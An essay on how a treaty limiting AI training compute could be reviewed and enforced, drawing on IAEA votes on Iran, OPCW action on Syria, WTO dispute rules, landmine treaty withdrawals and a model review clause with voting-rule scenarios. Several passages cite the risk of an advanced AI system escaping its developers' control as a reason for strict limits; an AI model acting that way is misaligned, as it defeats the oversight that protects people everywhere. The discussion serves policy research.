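Yearly cuts to a training limit do not stop a state from secretly ignoring them. To respond, the other parties need evidence, a body that can find a breach, and a consequence. An accused state with a veto at any of these steps can usually end the matter there, as Russia did at the 2022 NPT review. Several treaties have removed that veto, though rarely at every step, and disputes have then tended to move to a step where the veto remained.

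### The nuclear agency's votes on Iran

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to its director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. If the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

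On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and Iran had cleaned up some of the sites and given explanations that the agency did not find credible. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the board treated this lack of cooperation as the breach and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, so it did not have to prove what Iran was hiding.

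It also put off reporting Iran to the Security Council while Iran and the United States were negotiating. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

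| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board: find Iran in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | IAEA board: demand full compliance and details of the uranium stockpile | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA board: demand information and access after a year without verification | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
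| 27 October 2026 | Security Council: adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Support for the board's resolutions grew while the agency's inspectors learned less. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A year later it could not say how much was left or where it was (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*). After the November vote, Iran cancelled an arrangement to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran argues that the attacks made safe access impossible. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran had also withheld access to all undamaged sites except the Bushehr power plant (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

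Russia and China could not stop the council from discussing Iran in October, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They could still veto any sanctions, which is why NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic. The same procedure worked better in 2006, because the permanent members were then willing to act against Iran. The council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

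Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made a harsher criticism in a letter described in the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. He pointed out that the attacks came less than a day after the 2025 finding and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for force. Israel had planned such an attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. But a state that expects a finding to lead to bombing has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

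### Naming the attacker in Syria

In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team, run jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed proposals to extend its mandate. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to move the work to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto.

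In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the executive council and hold office in the organisation. Syria was still bound by all its duties under the convention.

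The penalty had little visible effect on President Assad's government, which never fully accounted for its weapons. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, when the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites that he had not declared. Despite Russia's objections, the investigators did establish a public record of who had carried out the attacks, so the 2018 vote succeeded if that was its purpose.

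### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Before 1995, governments adopted rulings in trade disputes by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. Governments reversed this rule when they created the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel's ruling now takes effect unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Because the winner would also have to agree to the rejection, adoption is practically automatic. Rulings on appeal and requests for permission to retaliate against a government that does not comply are also approved unless all members agree to reject them.

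This sometimes constrained even the United States. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush withdrew his in December. Antigua and Barbuda had less success after winning a case over American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore. Both rulings were binding, but their consequences depended on the size of the winner's economy.

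The reform had left one ordinary veto in place, because members still choose the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. The body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and in December 2019 it was down to one. If a government loses a case and appeals, the body now cannot hear the appeal, so the ruling stays unresolved.

Under administrations of both parties, the United States complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated their own past rulings as binding precedent, and created obligations that governments had never negotiated. Many trade lawyers took these complaints seriously. A government that cannot block a ruling will care much more about who makes it, and if it has no way to correct judges it considers wrong, it may decide it would rather have no judges.

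Negotiators of an AI treaty could reduce this risk by keeping judges in office until someone replaces them, and filling vacancies by vote if the parties can't reach consensus within a few months. They should also give the parties a way to overrule an interpretation for future cases, perhaps by a large majority. Overruling an interpretation would be slower than blocking appointments, but it would leave the court working.

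### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal reversed the effect of the veto in a similar way. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, but any state in the deal could notify the council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted without American, British and French consent.

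Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September four council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A last attempt by Russia and China to delay the process failed by the same vote, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions were legally restored. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, and so had lost the right to give notice. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which took the matter off the council's agenda. The Europeans reply that they started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment, and that sanctions restored before the expiry date remain in force after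 it.

The resolution specified what would happen after a valid notice but not who would decide whether a notice was valid, and no neutral body exists to settle the question. The United States had exposed this gap in 2020, when it tried to bring back the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Most of the council held that it no longer had the right to do so, and the attempt failed.

Monitoring was another weak point. The sanctions returned automatically, but the United States wanted a new decision on the panel of experts that monitors them. Russia and China vetoed it in September 2026, with 11 members in favour and two abstaining (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The UN General Assembly then debated the veto (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*), as it has after every veto since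 2022, but it cannot overturn one. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions, while Russia and China say they are not obliged to impose such measures on Iran.

An AI treaty with automatic penalties would therefore need to name the person or panel that certifies the trigger, and to fund the monitors in advance. The simplest triggers are facts that hardly anyone can dispute. When the nuclear agency's board reported Iran in September 2026, one member could not vote because it was behind on its contributions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No government had to accuse that member of missing its payments. A treaty could suspend the vote of a party that has not filed its list of AI chips by the deadline.

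### Evidence of a secret training run

Uranium particles can reveal nuclear work many years after it ends. A training run leaves less evidence, because its product is a file that fits on a few disks. Inspectors would have to look mainly at chips, electricity, records and people.

Scher and colleagues would require each party to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to update the list at least every 90 days. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also require slower cables at sites that are only supposed to run finished models, because training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips.

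Inspectors could then check what operators say they are doing. An operator would declare each job and save intermediate copies of any model it trained. Inspectors would pick a stretch at random, run the same code and data again from one saved copy, and see whether they arrived at the next. They would also compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. If an operator had disguised 5% of its work, rerunning 60 random samples would turn up at least one false one with a probability of

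1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% were false, they would need about 300 samples for the same confidence. Military data centres would be harder to check because Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to sensitive sites.

Undeclared sites are the larger problem. The next table shows how long different numbers of chips, running at half their rated speed, would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

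| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How others might find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | The building and its power use are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Intelligence agencies could probably locate the site |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Sales records, police work or an informant |
| 16 | 4 years | No duty to declare them |

In Scher and colleagues' assessment of what intelligence agencies could find, a thousand chips might go undetected by satellites and still exceed the limit in a month. But a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take 10,000 chips nearly eight months, and many engineers would know about it. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting breaches, and offer them and their families asylum.

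Chips might eventually report their own use, but Scher and colleagues estimate that developing hardware that could withstand tampering by a capable government would realistically take two to five years. Until then, people would have to be on site.

How much inspectors have to prove also depends on the type of rule. Under a compute limit, they only need to count operations, and the MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to judge whether a model was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may not be able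 to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial with volunteers. The accused state would still dispute the result, but it would have fewer grounds for doing so.

### Who judges the evidence

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any declared training run above 10²² operations, so either country can block the other's run. But inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the two-member executive council, as does finding that someone has broken the agreement. The articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

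The draft partly makes up for this by sending all the inspectors' data to both governments, which would reach their own conclusions. That may be enough for Washington and Beijing, but it would not persuade a third country that received contradictory verdicts and had to decide whether to impose sanctions on one of its main trading partners.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose the opposite default. Any party can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Yet in nearly 30 years no party has requested an inspection of this kind. A request is a public accusation, it invites a counter-request, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

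An AI treaty could make inspections less insulting by making them routine. The draft caps them at 20 per country per year. If the United States and China each routinely used several a year, an inspection at a suspicious site would attract less attention. Findings could go to a panel of specialists whom both governments had approved before any dispute, with no nationals of the accuser or the accused. The panel would also have to work quickly, because the draft gives a state five days to respond to a complaint, and 10,000 chips could break the limit twice in that time.

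### Penalties and who could block them

A finding tells the parties that a breach has occurred, but somebody still has to act on it.

| Consequence | Who could stop it | Effect on a small country | Effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of voting rights | Nobody, if the treaty makes it automatic | Loses its say | Loses any veto over the limit, but could ignore later decisions |
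| Restrictions on chip exports | The governments that control the supply | Severe | Serious for China, though the United States already restricts sales |
| Tariffs and other trade measures | Each government decides for itself | Severe | Costly to both sides |
| Suspension of treaty duties by other parties | Nobody, but they may disagree about the breach | Small, unless a rival can train large models | Serious, because the other could resume training |
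| Referral to the Security Council | Any permanent member | Possible sanctions | None |

Export restrictions would deter China more if the treaty first relaxed them, because China has less to fear from restrictions it already faces. The United States is also limited in what it could do alone, since its most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. Other governments have less leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

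The Security Council is the least useful option against a permanent member. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Eleven council members voted for a resolution calling for compliance with the ruling, but the United States vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but that rule does not cover enforcement, and members have rarely applied it.

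Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties respond without any institution to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty without the accused state's agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend its duties towards the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent party can suspend its duties towards all parties. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a treaty on frontier AI would probably qualify too. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

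Article 60 does not say who decides whether there was a breach. In 2019 the United States suspended a treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, after years of accusing Russia of deploying one. Russia denied the accusation and also suspended the treaty. By August the treaty had ended, and both countries were free to build the missiles.

That is an awkward precedent for AI, because suspending a training limit allows more of the activity the treaty was meant to prevent. The parties could allow a narrower response. If China trained a model with ten times the permitted computing, for example, the United States might train one of the same size under inspection, while all other duties stayed in force. Matching the breach restores the balance if the main worry is military advantage, but it doubles the risk if any sufficiently advanced model could escape its developers' control.

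Scher and colleagues take the second view and go much further. As a last resort, they would let a party sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. Such threats might deter a small state, but they could start a war between nuclear powers. The strikes on Iran also show that force can leave inspectors knowing less than before.

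### Would the United States or China feel bound?

Finke assumes that states that breach the agreement would face only minor material penalties, and that the main harm would be to their reputation. Defenders of consensus can build a good case on this assumption. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals for decades without a court or a binding vote, because each wanted the other to stay within the limits. On this view, a formal finding adds little to what the two governments already know from their own intelligence.

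In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties until it was gone, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. His government then took the radar down, although no ruling required it to.

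But that took six years, during which the half-built radar was harmless, whereas a secret training run might succeed in months. The threat to resume training also works only if the country making it can still catch up, so it is weakest when a breach has given the violator a large lead. And reputation did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, which other governments could not prove existed. Finke adds that reputation matters most while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest, and that they may not always gain from it.

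The two countries can also hurt each other economically. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need. Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions. Neither needed a treaty body's permission. Such pressure could support an AI agreement, but the two governments also use it in ordinary trade disputes. Third countries may therefore be unable to tell whether a new restriction is a response to a breach or part of the rivalry. An independent finding would help them tell, and would make it harder for either government to use an invented breach as an excuse to leave.

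Finke mentions a stronger arrangement that would not depend on goodwill. Each country's AI chips would need digital keys held by the others. Any one of them could halt development by withholding its key, and an accused state could not veto that. The hardware does not exist yet, and a government might withhold its key during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Requiring keys only for large training clusters would keep hospitals and banks running, but each government would still have to trust a rival with the power to stop its most valuable research.

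## When one state blocks the review: other forums and smaller groups

When one state blocks a review, the other parties can still make a separate treaty without the objector's permission, because a new treaty binds only the states that join it. Governments have done this for four kinds of weapons agreement since the 1990s, each time after consensus talks had stalled or failed.

| Treaty | Where consensus fell short | How states adopted the treaty | Who stayed outside |
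|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (1997) | CCW review of 1995–96 | At Oslo on 18 September 1997, without a vote | United States, Russia, China and India, among others |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | CCW review of November 2006 | In Dublin on 30 May 2008, without a vote | United States, Russia and China, among others |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | UN conference, 28 March 2013 | In the UN General Assembly on 2 April 2013, by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Russia, and the United States, which signed but never ratified |
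| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | NPT reviews and the Conference on Disarmament | At a UN conference on 7 July 2017, by 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | All nine nuclear-armed states |

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. They wrote the text in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds vote settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 122 states signed the treaty.

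Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It opened separate talks in February 2007, three months after the CCW's parties had failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty, and governments finished the treaty within 16 months. The United States stayed away but still had some influence through its allies, which obtained a clause that lets their forces take part in operations with countries that use these weapons.

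The United States, Russia and China then backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In November 2011, about 50 states that supported the stricter treaty used the consensus rule to block the protocol, because they thought it would make newer munitions look acceptable. The United States replied that the protocol would have covered countries that held most of the world's stockpile and were not bound by the stricter treaty.

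The Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess weapons exports for the risk of atrocities, took a quicker route. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the finished text on the last day of the conference. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, since nobody had defined consensus, but Russia protested. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where they could vote, and won five days later. The main arms exporters had already taken part in negotiating the text, so supporters kept some of them when they changed forums. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020. This route suits cases where the objectors are isolated and their participation is not essential.

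### A ban without the countries that have the weapons

The nuclear ban treaty is the opposite case, because no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The treaty, in force since January 2021, forbids its members to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

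VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates broadly agreed on eliminating nuclear weapons, helping victims of nuclear testing and working on a way to verify disarmament. Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT review that spring, spoke at the conference. Agreement was easier this time partly because the countries that would have to disarm were absent.

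Supporters hope the ban on nuclear weapons will make them less respectable and eventually change policy in the countries that have them. They can take some encouragement from the landmine treaty, whose members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States never joined but hardly used these mines for about three decades after 1991, so a treaty may influence a state that has not consented to it. But American generals could do without most landmines, while none of the nuclear powers thinks it can give up its nuclear weapons if its rivals keep theirs.

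### Why five countries left the landmine ban

No state withdrew from the landmine treaty until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

When the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty, Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, defended the decision, saying "the enemy that is fighting, unfortunately, is not bound by any conventions" (TRT World, *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*). Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty earlier that month. In March 2026, days after withdrawing from the landmine treaty, Poland announced plans to acquire 14.7 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing them in 2027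 (ABC Color, *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona*, 2026).

A state's withdrawal from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines cannot take effect while that state is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, which summarises a report by campaigners who monitor the treaty, notes that Ukraine is using and producing new mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones.

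The treaty still has about 162 parties, and Lebanon joined during a conflict in 2026. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Including Russia might not have prevented the problem, since Russia accepted the CCW's weaker rules on mines and laid them widely anyway. But the withdrawals show that when a treaty binds a state and leaves out the rival it fears, the state may comply for decades while the threat seems remote, then leave when the threat grows.

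### Leaving or staying after Geneva

Campaigners wanted to repeat the landmine strategy after the CCW's review in November 2026 produced only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules elsewhere. The AI researcher Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement". The International Committee of the Red Cross was more cautious and did not insist on a particular forum. A News reported that the committee urged states to find a way to hold the negotiations 163 countries had called for.

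Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes him as saying that a separate process like Norway's would depend on how the CCW's work in 2027 and 2028 turns out, and on whether the majority is willing to move if that work fails. Whether any government has offered to host such a process is unconfirmed.

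Campaigners have made this threat before. In June 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019) warned the CCW's delegates that states keen to act would "move down another path" if the forum remained "all talk and no action" for another two years. When the 2021 review failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hoped for treaty negotiations in 2022, but none took place.

The General Assembly approved informal talks in New York in 2024, open to countries outside the CCW. But Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a small number of states had first weakened the resolution so that it would not start treaty negotiations. Those states had no veto, so the sponsors probably accepted weaker wording to win a larger majority. This suggests that leaving a consensus forum does not end the pressure to compromise. Russia and the United States also have less reason to make concessions each time supporters threaten to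 leave and then stay.

Many supporters of a treaty would rather stay in the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, 76 states favoured negotiations, and 70 of them were CCW parties, Human Rights Watch reported. Before the review, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting the negotiations in the CCW (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

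They have good reasons. The United States, Russia and Israel are developing these weapons, and inside the CCW their military experts have to explain what they could accept. Rules these states helped to write, even fairly weak ones, might restrain more weapons than a strict treaty among countries that have few. One diplomat who attended the talks said a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate", according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, wanted governments to start work the following Monday.

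Waiting two more years is reasonable if the talks succeed, but if they fail, armies will have grown more dependent on the weapons in the meantime. Supporters could limit the delay by preparing a treaty outside the CCW now. A host government might set a signing date in early 2029, much as Canada did for landmines, and cancel the event if the CCW adopts a binding protocol first. Russia and the United States would then know that another veto would lead to an outside treaty, although they might not mind one that left them free to continue.

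### What an AI treaty could do without the leading powers

About 130 countries held landmines in the late 1990s. Each country that gave them up made some people safer, whatever Russia or China did, because a mine injures people only where somebody has laid it. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage in any country with an internet connection, including countries that had banned it.

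Capability is also much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Even assuming a slightly lower combined share, with 60% of the world's AI chips in the United States and 25% in China, a treaty between those two countries would cover 85% of the chips, while a treaty that every other country joined would cover only 15%. If the main danger comes from the largest training runs, a strict limit that neither leading power accepts would barely reduce it.

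Other countries have some leverage, because AI chipmaking depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. The European Union could keep untested models out of its market, and countries with cheap electricity could refuse to host data centres for companies that exceed the limit. Together, these governments might push the leading powers to negotiate. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be taking a great risk. Public pressure may also be weaker than it was over landmines, when campaigners could show photographs of injured children, because a training run has no visible victims until something goes wrong.

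A smaller treaty would be more useful for rules that do not depend on restraint by the largest developers. Its members could share reports of AI incidents and agree on tests for models sold in their countries. They could also prepare the inspection methods that a wider agreement would need.

Willing parties to an existing treaty may be able to change it among themselves without leaving it. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty does not forbid it and the parties respect the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose. After the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization, the European Union, China and other members found a comparable solution. In 2020 they agreed to use arbitrators for appeals in disputes with one another. This restored appeals among the participants, but not in cases involving the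 United States. A lower training limit adopted this way would have the same gap, because it would not restrain the government that had blocked it.

### Starting with the leading powers

Governments can also begin with the few countries that matter most. In the early 1960s, 17 countries were discussing a nuclear test ban in Geneva without reaching agreement. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met separately in Moscow and agreed on a text in ten days. They banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 other countries signed within months. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

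The agreement ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but it did little to slow the arms race, because the three founders kept testing underground. Each founder also kept a veto over amendments, which need the approval of a majority of all parties, including all three founders. In 1991 other members used their right to call an amendment conference and tried to extend the ban to all tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, so it could not pass.

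An AI agreement between the United States and China could have a similar structure, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each could still block anything, but there would be fewer possible objectors. Suppose each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

With two states, each 20% likely to object, the chance that neither objects would be 0.8², or 64%. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of a smaller group, because great powers were among the objectors in most of the failed weapons reviews. Excluding all other states would prevent a dispute between two minor parties from blocking a cut in the training limit, but it would not make the United States and China trust each other.

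Reciprocity would be more direct. If China stopped declaring its AI chips, the United States could withhold its own declaration the same day. In a treaty with 128 parties, withholding it would also punish the 126 governments that had kept their promises. The danger is that neither country would then resume its declarations. When Russia stopped exchanging data under New START in 2023, the United States withheld its own data, and the exchange was still suspended when the treaty expired.

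The two governments would probably have to start with something narrower than a cap. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Swiss security institute GCSP, identifies four dangers that worry policymakers in both countries: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. It suggests testing models for these dangers before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

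The proposed tests would apply to models trained with at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, if they were also much more capable than earlier models. The article recommends that governments review that threshold as algorithms improve. But agreeing on the dangers is much easier than agreeing to restrict development. The American executive order that the article offers as a template sets up voluntary testing and rejects mandatory licences. A treaty modelled on that order would contain no training limit for reviews to update.

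### When others would have to join

How long two states could manage alone depends on where they set the limit. At half their rated speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need nearly eight months to perform 10²⁷ operations, so few other countries could break a limit that high soon. But a thousand of them could break the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ in under a month, so the agreement would need to include every country that has a modest data centre or where an American or Chinese company might build one. Each time a review lowered the limit to keep up with better training methods, more countries would need to join.

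Many of them may be suspicious. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that UN members agreed in 2024. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries asked during those negotiations whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to AI, and feared a repeat of the NPT. A limit drafted by the United States and China would strengthen that suspicion, because it might look like an attempt to protect their lead. A cap that let their existing models stay in use would protect it to some extent.

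The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in 1967, but they accepted changes, including the disarmament duty in Article VI, because they needed other countries to join. The founders of an AI treaty could similarly offer access to approved models and computing for medicine or education to attract members, with a schedule written into the treaty so that the access would be hard to withdraw later. They could also restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members.

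New members would want a say in decisions, but giving each one a veto would gradually recreate the problem the small group was meant to avoid. If the founders kept the veto over the training limit for themselves, some governments would refuse to join. Others might accept this arrangement if they could see the terms, and still have time to change them, before the two leading powers signed.

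## A model review clause tried on three disputes

A government invited to join an AI agreement would want to know how the agreement's review clause would work in a dispute. The clause below is an illustration for an invented agreement that has 20 parties and bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Two of the parties, Estmark and Westria, are leading AI powers.

1. By 1 March each year, the inspectors measure how much more efficient AI training has become and recommend a new training limit. They may also recommend changes to technical definitions and inspection methods.
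2. Every two years, the parties review the whole agreement. A simple majority approves the agenda, and the parties decide each item separately.
3. A proposal passes if no party objects in writing before the chair announces the result. If a party objects, negotiations continue for 14 days and the parties then vote under *[voting rule]*. Postponing the vote takes two-thirds of those voting. A new limit binds every party after 30 days.
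4. If the parties have not adopted a new limit by 31 December, the old one falls by half. All other duties continue.
5. If one party accuses another of exceeding the limit, specialists whom all the parties approved in advance report within ten days. The other parties then decide whether a breach occurred. The accused party may speak, but it may not vote or object. If the others find a breach, it loses its vote until inspectors confirm that it is complying.

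The agenda rule is a response to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties to the chemical convention already approve their agenda by simple majority under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013). But those rules also let a simple majority adjourn a debate. Opponents stopped the shipping vote in 2025 with that kind of adjournment, so the clause requires a two-thirds majority for a postponement.

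The default is a compromise. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, halving the limit annually still lets effective compute grow 1.5-fold a year. After five years without a decision, effective compute would have grown 7.6-fold, compared with 243-fold under an unchanged limit. States that want a tight limit have a reason to negotiate because effective compute keeps growing, and so do states that want a loose one, because the limit falls if they block every decision.

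Paragraph 3 leaves the voting rule blank. There are four candidates.

| Voting rule | When a proposal passes | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict consensus | Nobody objects; there is no vote | Convention on conventional weapons |
| Two-thirds rule | At least two-thirds of those voting say yes | Conference of the chemical convention |
| Leading-power rule | As above, and more than half of the leading powers voting say yes | Adjustments under the ozone treaty |
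| 90-day rule | Nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise 14 days of talks and a two-thirds vote | Changes to the chemical convention's lists |

The next table applies them to three disputes, each starting from the original limit. Pellan is a minor party with a few data centres and no frontier developer.

| Dispute | Strict consensus | Two-thirds rule | Leading-power rule | 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
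| Pellan alone opposes cutting the limit to a third | No cut; the limit halves on 31 December | Cut passes, 19 to 1 | Cut passes, 19 to 1, with both leading powers in favour | Cut passes, 19 to 1, after up to 104 days |
| Westria and two others oppose the cut; 15 support it and 2 abstain | No cut; the limit halves on 31 December | Cut passes, 15 to 3 | No cut, because only one leading power supports it; the limit halves on 31 December | Cut passes, 15 to 3, after up to 104 days |
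| Westria rejects a finding that it broke the limit, and cannot vote | No finding, because six other parties object | Breach found, 12 to 6 | Breach found, 12 to 6, with Estmark the only leading power voting | Breach found, 12 to 6, after up to 104 days |
| The same, but Westria can vote | No finding | No finding, 12 to 7 | No finding, 12 to 7 | No finding, 12 to 7 |

### A minor party objects

The inspectors report that training has become three times as efficient and advise cutting the limit from 10²⁵ operations to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Nineteen parties agree and Pellan objects. Under strict consensus, Pellan's objection keeps the limit at 10²⁵ for the rest of the year, after which it halves to 5 × 10²⁴. Under the other rules, the cut passes with 19 of 20 votes (95%).

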